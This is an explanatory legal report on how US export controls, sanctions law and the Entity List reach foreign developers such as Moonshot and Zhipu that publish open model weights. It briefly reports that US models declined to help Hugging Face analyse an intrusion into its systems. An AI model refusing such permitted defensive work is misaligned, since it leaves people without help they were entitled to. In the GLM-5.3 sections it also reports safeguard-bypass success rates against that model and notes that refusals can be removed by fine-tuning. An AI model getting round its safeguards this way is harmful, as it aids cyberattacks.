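# US legal reach over foreign developers publishing open model weights

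## How foreign weights are published and where US law can touch them

Open weights are the trained numerical parameters of an AI model, published so that anyone can download, run and modify them. Many come from outside the United States, chiefly from Chinese companies such as Moonshot AI, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, and from Mistral in France. US companies increasingly build on the Chinese models because they cost less and perform about as well as domestic ones, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). Parts of the US government have tried more than once to restrict the Chinese models.

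The US government has no general power to order a laboratory in Beijing or Paris not to publish model weights. Its powers apply instead to the chips the laboratory trains on, the company's suppliers and customers, the American websites that store the files, and the American firms that sell access to the running model. Their effect depends on where the files are and who is handling them at the time.

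### One release, from chips to customers

A language model's weights are the numbers used in its arithmetic operations. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) describes them as the parameters that encode what a trained model has learned. The weights and a comparatively small amount of code defining the model's structure make up the whole working system. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) distinguishes having the weights from using a model remotely through a company's servers, since someone who has the weights can run and adapt the model without depending on any central provider.

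Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, announced its model Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and released the weights on 27 July. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and its files take up 1.56 terabytes (Willison 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*).

Moonshot trained its model on chips from the US company Nvidia. The Next Web, citing Bloomberg, reported that the training cluster had 20,000 Nvidia chips in Alibaba's cloud. Bloomberg's sources identified them as H200s; Alibaba disputes the type of chip but not the deal. Three people told The Information that the training also used Blackwell chips, a newer generation that US rules are meant to keep from Chinese firms. Michael Kratsios, a senior White House official, said that Moonshot had acquired servers containing Blackwell chips and used others in Thailand. Tom's Hardware reported that buying the chips is illegal for a Chinese company. Renting them abroad is apparently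 allowed unless the proposed Remote Access Security Act takes effect.

Developers train models on their own or rented machines, and US companies have little part in training beyond supplying the hardware. The exception is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on another model's outputs. The US company Anthropic has accused DeepSeek of extracting capabilities from its Claude models by systematically querying them.

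Moonshot then uploaded K3 to Hugging Face, a US company whose site is the usual place to publish weights and held more than two million public models by 2025. Moonshot's model card, the descriptive page that goes with the files, also links to ModelScope, a similar site that Alibaba runs in China. When a developer posts weights to both sites, only Hugging Face must obey US orders.

Downloading the weights takes a line or two of code. The K3 page on Hugging Face gives commands for Hugging Face's own Transformers library, for the packaging tool Docker, and for vLLM and SGLang, two open-source programs that run large models. The US hardware firms Dell and Nvidia also help users run the model. Dell's section of Hugging Face carries Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* card and matches the model to a Dell server with Nvidia B300 chips. Nvidia publishes its own card, which lists GB300s as the test hardware.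 Few people can run K3 at home, since Moonshot recommends at least 64 of Nvidia's H20 chips. But programs such as Ollama and LM Studio run compressed versions of smaller open models on consumer machines, where no cloud company can see them being used.

The licence in Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* repository lets anyone copy, modify, redistribute and sell the files. Moonshot cannot recall a copy once somebody has it.

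Most people who use a model of this size will probably never download it. They will use hosted inference, in which a provider runs the model on its own machines and charges for the output. On release day, OpenRouter, a US service that passes requests to such providers, offered K3 from seven of them, mostly at Moonshot's own price of $3 per million input tokens (word fragments) and $15 per million output tokens. Moonshot had run short of computing capacity and put new subscribers on a waiting list, so the other hosts were meeting demand that it could not.

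Hosting also creates a legal tie that downloading does not. Under the K3 licence, a company that sells access to models and has revenue above $20 million in any twelve months, counting its affiliates, must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use. A large US cloud company that hosts K3 therefore has a contract with a Beijing firm and probably owes it payments. That gives the US government far more to act on than it has with a student who downloads the file and only accepts the licence.

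### The grounds of US jurisdiction

Two bodies of law do most of the work. The first is the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces. They cover "items", a word that takes in goods, software and technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734* sets out what makes an item or an activity "subject to the EAR":

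- Location. Every item in the United States qualifies, even one passing through on its way between two other countries.
- Origin. A US-origin item stays subject to the EAR wherever it goes. So does a foreign-made item with enough controlled US content in it, in most cases more than 25% by value, or more than 10% for the most heavily embargoed countries.
- Production. Under the foreign direct product rules, some items made abroad qualify because the maker used specified US technology or software, or a plant whose essential equipment came from such technology.
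- Persons. BIS regulates certain activities of US persons anywhere in the world, mostly support for weapons of mass destruction and military intelligence. It can also issue orders against named persons, foreign ones included.

The second is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the statute behind most US sanctions. Once the president has declared an emergency over a foreign threat, the U.S. Code's *§ 1702. Presidential authorities* lets him block or prohibit dealings in property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. Either the person dealing or the property must be "subject to the jurisdiction of the United States".

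A foreign laboratory that publishes weights from its home country is outside nearly all of these rules. Moonshot, for example, is not a US person, and a file it makes in China and posts on a Chinese server is neither in the United States nor of US origin. Sanctions could stop Americans from dealing with the company, but they would not require Moonshot to keep its weights private. Even a BIS order naming Moonshot would affect it only through its need for American goods.

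The production ground is the hardest to dismiss, because K3 was trained on American-designed chips. To treat the weights as a foreign direct product of US technology, BIS would have to argue that a cluster of processors is a "plant" and the weights are its output. The regulation defines a plant's major component as equipment essential to producing an item, including testing equipment, which describes a chip factory much better than a data centre. Each foreign direct product rule also applies only to specified kinds of product going to specified countries or users, and the control list has no entry for model weights. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* explains that a January 2025 rule would have created one but exempted openly published weights. The Trump administration dropped that rule in May 2025. Above all, published material is excluded from jurisdiction based on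 location, origin or production. The powers over persons have no such exclusion, but they cover only the narrow activities and the orders described above.

### The published exclusion

Once a foreign developer uploads weights to Hugging Face, any copy on a US server is an item in the United States, and sending that copy to a user in Berlin is an export. On location alone, BIS would have the same jurisdiction over Moonshot's file as over one from a California laboratory.

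Section 734.3 of the regulations removes that jurisdiction for information and software that are "published". The eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* treats unclassified technology or software as published once it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Its examples include open subscriptions, public libraries, conferences that anyone interested can attend, and posting on internet sites available to the public. An open Hugging Face page closely matches the last example. The exclusion covers both "technology" and "software", so it doesn't depend on which category weights fall into, a point lawyers can dispute.

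So foreign weights on a US server escape export control through this one provision, and it has some soft spots.

K3's licence restricts what large hosting businesses may do with the model and requires very large products to display its name. These are mainly limits on use, whereas the definition of "published" concerns limits on passing the material along, so K3 very probably counts as published. But a hosting business above the licence's revenue threshold would need Moonshot's agreement before redistributing the files commercially, and an official could cite that requirement as a restriction on dissemination.

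Weights that a developer has staged privately on a US server before release are not yet published, so the exclusion for published material in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) does not yet cover them. A related exclusion covers the results of fundamental research that the researchers intend to publish, but not work that a company has decided to keep proprietary. In practice this gap matters little by itself, because an item can be subject to the EAR without needing a licence. Unlisted items fall into a residual category, EAR99, and need a licence mainly for embargoed countries, restricted parties and prohibited uses.

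The larger weakness is that BIS wrote the exclusion and can rewrite it. Part 734 distinguishes the authority Congress has granted from the extent to which BIS has exercised it, and the exclusion concerns only the latter. BIS has already made exceptions to the exclusion. It controls published encryption software unless the software meets certain conditions, and since 2020 it has controlled files posted online that a machine tool can use directly to produce a firearm. A similar exception for model weights would bring copies on US servers under control, but not a copy that had only ever been on ModelScope. It would probably be challenged under the First Amendment, whose values the exclusion partly reflects.

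Customers of hosted inference never receive the weights, and BIS has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the EAR. The Commerce Department departed from that view on 12 June 2026 by sending Anthropic an is-informed letter, a notice that a named company needs a licence for specified items. The letter covered access by any foreign national to two Claude models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic then withdrew both from everyone. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the legal basis doubtful, because a user who prompts a model sees neither its weights nor its source code. Both models were unpublished and belonged to Anthropic. A similar letter to a US host of K3 would face the same objection, as well as the exclusion for published items.

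### The informational materials exemption

IEEPA's informational materials exemption, also known as the Berman Amendment, denies the president authority to regulate or prohibit, "directly or indirectly", the import or export of "any information or informational materials". It applies whether or not the exchange is commercial and "regardless of format or medium of transmission". The statute's non-exhaustive examples include publications, films, CD-ROMs and news wire feeds. Congress passed the first version in 1988 and widened it in 1994, when it added the words about format.

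An exception for material under certain export controls applies only to exports. The operator of a US website that sends K3 to a user abroad therefore has to consider the exception, but an American who downloads K3 from China does not, because that is an import.

The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the Treasury agency that administers sanctions, reads the exemption narrowly. Its conditions appear in the Iran sanctions regulations, which FindLaw reproduces, and in nearly the same words in other programmes:

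- The material must be "fully created and in existence" at the date of the transaction. K3 passes. An advance payment towards K4, a larger successor that Moonshot is already discussing, would not.
- The exemption does not cover substantive alteration or enhancement. A US firm that Moonshot hired to fine-tune a model would lose its protection. The position of a firm that modifies its own copy, with no involvement from Moonshot, is less clear.
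- It does not cover marketing, business consulting or help in creating the material. A promotional partnership between a US cloud company and a sanctioned laboratory would probably fail here.
- It does not cover exports of software subject to the EAR, or of equipment and network capacity for transmitting data.

The last condition links sanctions law to export controls. Published weights meet it because they are not subject to the EAR. If BIS narrowed the exclusion for published material, US hosts sending weights abroad could also lose part of their protection against sanctions.

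All of this assumes that weights are informational materials, which is uncertain. The statute's wording favours that reading, because "any information" is broad and a CD-ROM can hold a program as well as text. OFAC's own rules also suggest that software can qualify. One provision of the Iran regulations, in CustomsMobile's *§ 560.418*, prohibits certain releases of technology or software unless the material meets the definition of informational materials, an exception that would be unnecessary if software never could. TURBOFAC's *OFAC russia FAQ 503*, a specialist commentary on sanctions, likewise treats software outside the EAR as eligible if it meets the other conditions.

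The best argument against treating model weights as exempt informational materials comes from the Justice Department's rules on transfers of sensitive data to foreign adversaries. The eCFR's *§ 202.226 Information or informational materials* limits the term to "expressive material" and excludes data that is "technical, functional, or otherwise non-expressive". A file of 2.8 trillion numbers that nobody can read and that is useful only when run looks functional. But the department wrote this definition for one programme, and the exemption that Congress passed does not contain the word "expressive". In 2020 two federal district courts relied on the exemption to block restrictions on the video app TikTok, though an app full of users' videos is an easier case than a weight file. On 23 June 2026 a company called Legion Legaltech argued in its suit over the Anthropic letter that an AI model is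 informational material.

The claim is strongest for a free download of a finished file and weakens the more an arrangement involves payment or services. Sharma thinks a true ban on downloads "may not even be lawful", and notes that every restriction Congress has enacted works through government purchasing. A sanction that barred a US host from paying Moonshot, or from running a joint service with it, would be much easier to defend, even if a court held that the weights themselves were exempt.

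### What each lever forbids

The Entity List, a BIS list of foreign parties, restricts what others may supply to the companies on it. An American who downloads a listed company's weights supplies it with nothing, and Zhipu has kept publishing while on the list. Axios reported that the Commerce Department considered listing several Chinese laboratories in 2025, and that this would effectively cut off US access without a licence, which overstates the legal effect. Any loss of access would come mostly from caution, for instance if a host worried about sending unpublished code back to the developer.

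Under the cyber sanctions rules that OFAC issued in the Federal Register (2022), US persons may not provide funds, goods or services to anyone on the SDN List, OFAC's list of blocked persons, or receive them from anyone on it. The prohibition extends to any company in which blocked persons together own 50% or more. OFAC's listed exemptions for this programme do not mention informational materials, but a regulation cannot override the limit in the statute.

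The ICTS rules cover what Americans acquire and use, and let the Commerce Department prohibit transactions in information and communications technology linked to a foreign adversary. These rules, too, are based on IEEPA, so the exemption is a possible defence. A takedown demand, such as a copyright notice, goes to whoever stores the file.

| Lever | Who must comply | What they may not do without permission |
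|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Anyone, in any country, who supplies items subject to the EAR | Supply those items to the listed company |
| Foreign direct product rules | Suppliers of specified foreign-made products, such as advanced chips | Send them to the countries or users that the rules cover |
| SDN List | US persons, and anyone dealing in property within US jurisdiction | Have almost any dealings with the blocked company |
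| ICTS rules | Persons under US jurisdiction | Acquire, import or use the prohibited technology |
| Takedown demands | The host that receives the demand, if US law applies to it | Keep serving the named copy, where the demand has legal force |

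## Zhipu: a publisher of open weights on the Entity List

Zhipu AI, which calls itself Z.ai outside China, was added to the Entity List on 16 January 2025, remains on it, and has continued to publish weights. Geopolitechs' *Zhipu AI*, a newsletter post from that week, called it the first Chinese language-model company on the list, so it offers the longest record of how a listing affects such a developer. Researchers from Tsinghua University founded Zhipu in Beijing in 2019, and it had released models openly since GLM-130B in 2022.

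### How BIS listed the company

BIS announced the decision in a Federal Register rule (2025) that named ten Zhipu companies and one unrelated firm working on chip lithography. The government can list a company only if it has reasonable cause to believe, based on specific facts, that the company is involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved in them. BIS explained the Zhipu listings in one sentence, which said the companies advance China's military modernisation "through the development and integration of advanced artificial intelligence research". It cited no particular project and did not mention open weights.

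The End-User Review Committee decides which companies go on the Entity List. The Commerce Department chairs it, and the other members come from State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury. A majority can add a company, but removing one or changing its entry takes a unanimous vote, so any single department can keep Zhipu on the list. BIS did not have to give notice or invite comments before adding Zhipu. The rule took effect the day it was published, though exporters had until 18 February to complete shipments already on their way. An addition binds exporters only once BIS publishes it, and BIS has not published one for DeepSeek.

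Since that day, anyone supplying Zhipu with any item subject to the EAR has needed a licence, and BIS reviews applications with a presumption of denial. The requirement covers even EAR99 items, which most companies in China can buy without a licence. Zhipu therefore cannot buy an ordinary American office server unless BIS grants the supplier a licence.

Geopolitechs also reported that Zhipu had received a "Footnote 4" designation, which would have applied a foreign direct product rule to many goods made outside the United States. The entries in the Federal Register carry no such footnote and cite only the general Entity List provision. A chip made in Taiwan therefore needs a licence for sale to Zhipu only if some other rule covers it, as the rules on advanced chips for China often do.

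Zhipu responded on 15 January, the day before the rule took effect. It said the decision lacked a factual basis and would not materially affect its business, because it had its own technology for every stage of building large models.

### What suppliers may not do and users may

The licence requirement applies when a listed company is the purchaser, an intermediary, the recipient or the end user of an item. Neither a US manufacturer nor a distributor in Singapore can sell Zhipu a rack of Nvidia servers without a licence. The same requirement covers commercial software and unpublished technical documents.

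Americans who download GLM weights supply nothing to Zhipu, so they may modify the model and sell products built on it. They may also pay Zhipu, because money is not an item subject to the EAR.

Americans need to take more care when using a model through Zhipu's servers than when running the downloaded weights. An engineer at a US chip company who pastes unpublished design documents into Zhipu's chatbot, for example, is sending technology to a listed company in China and needs a licence. If the same engineer runs the downloaded model on their employer's machines, nothing goes to Zhipu. The listing therefore gives Americans a reason to prefer Zhipu's open weights to its paid service.

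The US government has used Zhipu's weights. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the Commerce Department, as BIS is, tests AI models. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI staff downloaded the model from Hugging Face and ran it on their own cloud servers, using Nvidia H200, B200 and B300 chips, instead of querying Zhipu's service.

### Whether a host supplies anything to Zhipu

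Hugging Face hosts Zhipu's account, zai-org, and stores its files. On the better reading, this needs no licence, because the Entity List restricts the supply of items, and storage, bandwidth and a web page are services. The open-source software that Hugging Face offers for running the weights is published, like the weights, and so falls outside the EAR.

Some dealings between a host and Zhipu could still involve an item. If Zhipu's staff in Beijing uploaded weights privately to a US server before a release and then downloaded them again, the host would arguably be exporting software to a listed company. The rule's wording covers this even though Zhipu already has the file.

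Engineering help is more likely to cause trouble. Hosts often prepare their software before a launch so that a new model works on the first day. *GLM-5* (GLM-5 Team, 2026), Zhipu's technical report on that model, lists Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud's Vertex AI and Hugging Face as launch partners in its acknowledgements. A partner's engineers would need a licence to send Zhipu unpublished code, but not to post the same code publicly.

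Zhipu has since made it harder for the largest hosts to avoid contact with the company. It released its models up to GLM-5.2 under the permissive MIT licence, which lets a cloud company host a model without speaking to the developer. GLM-5.3, however, has a custom licence, as Brand and Lambert (2026) point out in *Latest open artifacts (#24)*. A business that sells access to the model, or fine-tuning of it, must pass a security review by Zhipu before any commercial use if the business and its affiliates have revenue above $10 billion in any twelve months. The clause exempts products with the model built in and services that only relay requests to other hosts, according to *GLM-5.3*, an analysis by the Italian technology firm noze.

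Amazon, Google and Microsoft are far above the threshold. Zhipu decides, within reason, what the review covers. If its reviewers asked a cloud provider for unpublished details of its security systems, answering would probably count as supplying technology to a listed company, and BIS would start from a presumption of refusing an export licence. Zhipu's own licence may thus have given the Entity List some effect on hosted inference in the United States, which the listing alone did not have.

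### Releases since the listing

Zhipu released GLM-4.5 and GLM-4.7 in 2025 and then four larger models in about seven months of 2026.

| Model | Weights published | Licence | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | February 2026 | MIT | First open-weight model to score 50 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, version 4.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | MIT | About 95% of Claude Opus 4.6's broader coding performance in independent tests |
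| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | MIT | Probably the most capable open-weight model at release, according to US government testers |
| GLM-5.3 | 25 August 2026 | Zhipu's own | The most cyber-capable open-weight model to date, according to the same testers |

GLM-5 has 744 billion parameters, about twice as many as GLM-4.5. TechBriefly's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.1 model surpassing competitors in benchmarks* (2026) contrasts an independent coding result for GLM-5.1 with Zhipu's claim that the model matched Opus 4.6. The GLM-5.2 model card, as quoted in SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard*, advertises "no regional limits".

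CAISI found GLM-5.2 similar overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was about six months older. GLM-5.2's hacking ability was close to that of Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack, it scored 21% of the available points, against 57% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. When testers checked its safeguards on ten exploit-building tasks, it never refused.

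Zhipu's models became more capable of cyber attacks within about ten weeks, with GLM-5.3. Zhipu announced the model on 14 August but held back the weights for safety work. Baptista and Chen reported that the company also planned to reserve the most sensitive cyber functions for verified users. According to noze, the weights came out on 25 August, three days before Zhipu's deadline. Zhipu's model card, *GLM-5.3*, reports an ExploitBench score of 54.4%, compared with 24.4% for GLM-5.2, under the company's own test conditions.

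CAISI's assessment, published on 17 September, described GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, while the same attacks failed against safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic sells a competing product, but CAISI's earlier tests of GLM-5.2 also found weak safeguards against exploit building. Anyone who holds the weights can also remove a model's refusals by further training.

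It is harder to establish which hardware Zhipu used to train these models. *GLM-5* describes how Zhipu adapted the model to seven Chinese chip platforms, including Huawei's Ascend. Zhipu also changed an attention design that DeepSeek had fitted to Nvidia's H800, so that generating text would take less computation on other chips. Both steps concern running the model, so they don't show that Zhipu trained it on Chinese hardware. The model card for GLM-5.3 lists ways to run the model on Ascend but doesn't name the chips used for training. GLM-5.3 also uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all of its improvement comes from later training.

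The card does list some American inputs. Zhipu ran many of its tests inside Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and used an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6-luna, to grade answers on one benchmark. Supplying Claude Code to Zhipu requires a licence unless the program counts as published software, but so many people can download it that keeping it from one company is very hard. The OpenAI model is probably outside the EAR because it is a hosted service.

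### Hugging Face's own use of GLM-5.2

In July 2026 Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 on its own infrastructure to analyse an intrusion into its systems. It used the Chinese model after US models declined to help, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Analysing an attack with a model involves asking it about malicious code, and a safety filter cannot easily distinguish an investigator's questions from an attacker's.

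When Hugging Face, a US company, had a security emergency, the most useful tool available was a model from Zhipu, which the US government had listed as a threat to national security. Hugging Face could legally use the model despite the listing, without a licence or any contact with Zhipu. Because it ran the model itself, the evidence from the intrusion stayed on its own machines.

The American security firms Graphistry and Semgrep also took an interest in GLM-5.2. Their tests found it on a par with leading US models at investigating incidents and finding flaws, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). It was the first open-weight model Graphistry had tested that it would recommend for such work. Graphistry's researchers also suggested that Zhipu might have distilled the model from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Zhipu did not respond to a request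 for comment.

The listing may still have a chilling effect. Some corporate lawyers probably advise against using any product of a listed company, and firms that quietly avoid GLM leave no public record of it. But the listing did not deter the largest American hosts from working with Zhipu on GLM-5. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party reported that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used across the US economy. They added that much of this use is hard to track because a company can adapt and rename a model before passing it on inside another product.

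### Other listed publishers

Huawei's case shows the same division between supply and publication on a larger scale. After BIS listed it in May 2019, Google stopped supplying its own apps and services for new Huawei phones. Huawei could still use Android's open-source core, which is available to anyone. While on the list, Huawei has also published its own software, including the AI framework MindSpore and the weights of some Pangu models. Its listing is much harsher than Zhipu's because a special foreign direct product rule extends it to many goods made outside the United States.

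BIS listed SenseTime, a company known for facial recognition, in October 2019 over the surveillance of Uyghurs and other minorities in Xinjiang. SenseTime has continued to publish models and code. BIS added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence in March 2025. American developers can still download the academy's BGE models, which turn text into numbers for use in search, from Hugging Face. The reasons for these listings differ, but none of the listings made it unlawful for an American to use what the organisation had published.

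### The rule on majority-owned affiliates

A listing traditionally covered only the companies that BIS named, so a legally separate subsidiary could keep buying American goods. Zhipu's ten entries are all for companies in China. If Zhipu had opened a subsidiary in Singapore, a supplier could have sold it ordinary US equipment unless the supplier knew the goods were for Zhipu in Beijing.

On 29 September 2025 BIS closed this gap with an interim rule. Kaniecki, Chang and Johnson (2025), in *BIS Significantly Expands Application of Export Control Restricted Party Lists*, explain that the rule extended the restrictions to any foreign company in which listed parties together owned 50% or more, directly or through other companies. Each such company was subject to the strictest terms that applied to any of its listed owners. If a company was over the threshold, a small Huawei stake could therefore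 subject it to the foreign direct product rule that applied to Huawei.

Liability was strict, so an exporter who did not know about the ownership could still break the rule. An exporter who knew of a listed owner but could not determine the size of its stake had to resolve the question or apply for a licence. The rule did not cover US subsidiaries of listed companies.

The rule was in force for about six weeks before BIS suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025, as part of a US-China trade truce. It was due to apply again from 10 November 2026 unless BIS extended the suspension, so a supplier dealing with an unlisted Zhipu subsidiary has to check for a later notice.

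Even in full force, the rule would not affect downloads. It widens the group of companies that suppliers must refuse, and it could make a US host look more closely at who is behind an account. Names already complicate that check. The main company's original entry, from January 2025, gives two aliases, Zhipu AI and Beijing Knowledge Atlas Technology, but not Z.ai, the name on its Hugging Face account, so a simple search for "Z.ai" would have missed the company.

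### Whether the listing failed

The argument that the listing failed rests on Zhipu's record since then. Seventeen months after the listing, Zhipu probably had the most capable open-weight model in the world. By CAISI's figures, the company was worth $7 billion when it went public in Hong Kong in January 2026 and $65 billion by mid-July. BIS listed Zhipu over its contribution to the Chinese military, and the company has since given everyone, including that military, a model that can build working cyberattacks.

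Defenders of the listing can reply that BIS never tried to stop publication. The rule requires a licence to supply items to Zhipu, so its success depends on whether Zhipu got fewer or worse chips and tools than it would otherwise have had. This is plainly right as a reading of the law. It also means that the listing was never a way to keep Zhipu's weights from American users, and there is no sign that it delayed their access to a finished model. Zhipu did hold back GLM-5.3 for eleven days, but it did so for its own safety work.

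The listing's effect on Zhipu's inputs is much less certain. Supporting seven kinds of Chinese chip takes engineering time that a company with free access to Nvidia hardware could use elsewhere. Reusing the base model of GLM-5.2 could reflect a shortage of computing power, but it could equally reflect a finding that later training was the cheapest way to improve. Zhipu did run into delays in late 2026, but US controls on advanced chips apply to all of China and would have restricted Zhipu without any listing. The listing mainly adds a bar on less advanced chips, ordinary servers and commercial software, and a safeguard if Washington relaxes the countrywide controls on China, since Zhipu would still face a presumption of denial.

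Measurements of the gap between open and closed models don't suggest a large slowdown. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, put GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks. In its internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, places GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on a different index. Zhipu might have been closer still without the listing, but nobody can observe that. If Graphistry's suspicion about distillation is correct, part of the progress came from the answers of American models, and the Entity List does not control answers delivered through a hosted service.

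## Huawei and rented chips: controlling what foreign developers train on

Most of the chips that train large AI models are made in Taiwan, so a shipment to a data centre in Malaysia may never pass through the United States. BIS controls such shipments through the foreign direct product rule. In 2020 it applied one version of the rule to a single company, Huawei, and it now applies another to advanced AI chips worldwide. Until November 2026 a Chinese developer could rent those chips in a third country. BIS has since restricted large rentals. This restriction can delay future Chinese models but doesn't affect weights already published.

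### How a chip made in Taiwan comes under US control

Section 734.9 of the EAR holds about a dozen foreign direct product rules, most of them built in the same way. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Section 734.9 Foreign “Direct Product” Rules (FDPR)* (2024) sets them side by side. An exporter has to check three conditions:

- US input. The item is the direct product of listed US technology or software, such as a chip design. It also qualifies if it comes from a plant, or from essential equipment in a plant, that is itself the direct product of such technology.
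- Foreign product. Some of the rules cover anything made with that input, and others only specified goods.
- Destination or party. The person shipping the item knows that it is going to a specified country, company or use. Under the EAR, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, so a seller can't escape by choosing not to ask.

An item that meets all three is subject to the EAR, though not every shipment of it needs a licence.

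Nvidia designs the H100, a chip widely used for training, in California, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures it. BIS defines a direct product as the "immediate product" of using the technology, and the finished chip is the immediate product of a US design. An AI chip designed in Shanghai would usually meet the condition too if TSMC made it, because TSMC's factories depend on American equipment.

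### Huawei in 2020

Huawei had been on the Entity List since May 2019, but TSMC kept making phone and server chips for it. The chips came from Taiwan and contained too little US content to be subject to the EAR, so the listing did not cover them.

In May 2020 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2020) created a new control for companies with a "footnote 1" beside their names on the Entity List, and gave that footnote to Huawei and its listed foreign affiliates. According to Greenberg Traurig's *US Commerce Department Issues New Export Restrictions Targeting Huawei*, the control covered anything Huawei produced or developed directly from certain US technology or software, such as a chip design drawn with American design programs. It also covered anything a foreign factory made from Huawei's designs on equipment derived from US technology. TSMC now needed a US licence to ship a Huawei-designed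 chip from Taiwan to Huawei.

The rule depended on Huawei having designed the chip. Huawei could still buy a standard phone chip from another designer, such as MediaTek in Taiwan, even if the same factory made it with the same machines. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020) removed the design condition in August. Under the current text of the bureau's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, it is enough that a footnote 1 company is a party to the transaction, or that the item will go into something the company makes, buys or orders.

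| Rule | US input | Foreign product | Destination or party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei, May 2020 | Listed electronics, computing and telecoms technology or software, or equipment derived from it | Huawei's own designs and goods made from them | Huawei and its listed affiliates |
| Huawei, since August 2020 | Much the same | Anything made with that input | Any deal to which they are a party, or goods going into their products |
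| Advanced computing, § 734.9(h) | A similar list | Advanced AI chips and computers containing them | Now anywhere in the world |

Because of the rule, TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in mid-September 2020. Huawei sold its Honor phone brand that November, and its revenue fell by nearly 30% in 2021. It returned to the high end of the phone market in August 2023 with a processor made by SMIC, a Chinese manufacturer. The rule set Huawei back about three years in that market and gave Chinese industry a strong reason to replace what it had lost. Skadden (2020) had warned of a similar effect, that foreign chipmakers might look for equipment from non-US suppliers.

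The rule applied to a physical product that few factories could make, and BIS could pressure those factories because they needed American machines. None of this affected the software Huawei published.

### The rule for AI chips, and the gap left by renting

The advanced computing rule in section 734.9(h) has the same structure but depends on the chip instead of a named buyer. It covers AI chips above set performance levels and the servers built from them. In late 2024, it applied to goods going to China or certain other countries, or to a company based in China or another arms-embargoed country, wherever the company took delivery. An Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore therefore could not avoid the rule by taking delivery there.

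BIS has since extended the rule to destinations worldwide. A covered chip shipped from Taiwan to Germany is subject to the EAR even if the German buyer needs no licence, and it remains subject to the EAR if the buyer later resells it.

A Chinese company could avoid these controls by renting computing time on chips abroad. If a Singaporean company bought the servers, installed them in Malaysia and sold computing time to a developer in Beijing, only data crossed China's border. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), traces BIS's view that cloud computing is outside the EAR to an advisory opinion of January 2009, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014. The 2009 opinion was written before anyone rented out clusters to train large language models.

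Megaspeed International, a Singapore company, used billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to build data centres across Southeast Asia and sold the capacity to Chinese technology companies, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*. US officials also suspect Megaspeed of diverting chips to China, which would have been illegal even before the US closed the loophole.

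### What the White House said about Moonshot

In a July 2026 post, White House official Kratsios accused Moonshot of acquiring Blackwell servers and using others in Thailand. He identified the chips as GB300s and said the ones in Thailand were "likely" for training, as Stan reported in *White House* (2026). He also accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model.

Kratsios treated the conduct as a breach of US export rules, but only the purchase would clearly have needed a licence. Renting chips owned by a Thai company was probably lawful in July, unless the supplier knew the work was for something like weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Kratsios was also inferring what Moonshot had used the Thai chips for, as his word "likely" indicates.

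Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, argued in response that the United States should embrace Chinese AI rather than ban it. His argument does not establish where Moonshot's chips came from.

### The remote access rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security released an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. The rule adds section 744.24 to the EAR. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced AI chips now needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre, in any country, that gives certain customers a "significant volume" of computing power.

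BIS regulates rented computing indirectly. It attached a condition to the movement of the chips and did not declare that renting out a computer is an export. The duty therefore falls on the chip seller and the data centre, and the Chinese developer has nothing to file. Wiley concludes that the old position on cloud computing still holds, but much more narrowly.

The rule covers customers headquartered in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China, Russia, Iran and Cuba. It also covers customers whose ultimate parent company is headquartered in one of these places, wherever the user is located, so Moonshot is covered even if it rents through a subsidiary in Singapore. Indirect access is included, so the rule should also cover Moonshot renting through a reseller. Mistral is not covered because it is a French company. The rule treats Moonshot and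 Zhipu the same way, although BIS has put only Zhipu on the Entity List.

BIS exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that picks products or videos for users of shops and social media. This could become a weak point, because chips that rank videos can also train a language model, and a data centre owner may find it hard to tell which they are being used for.

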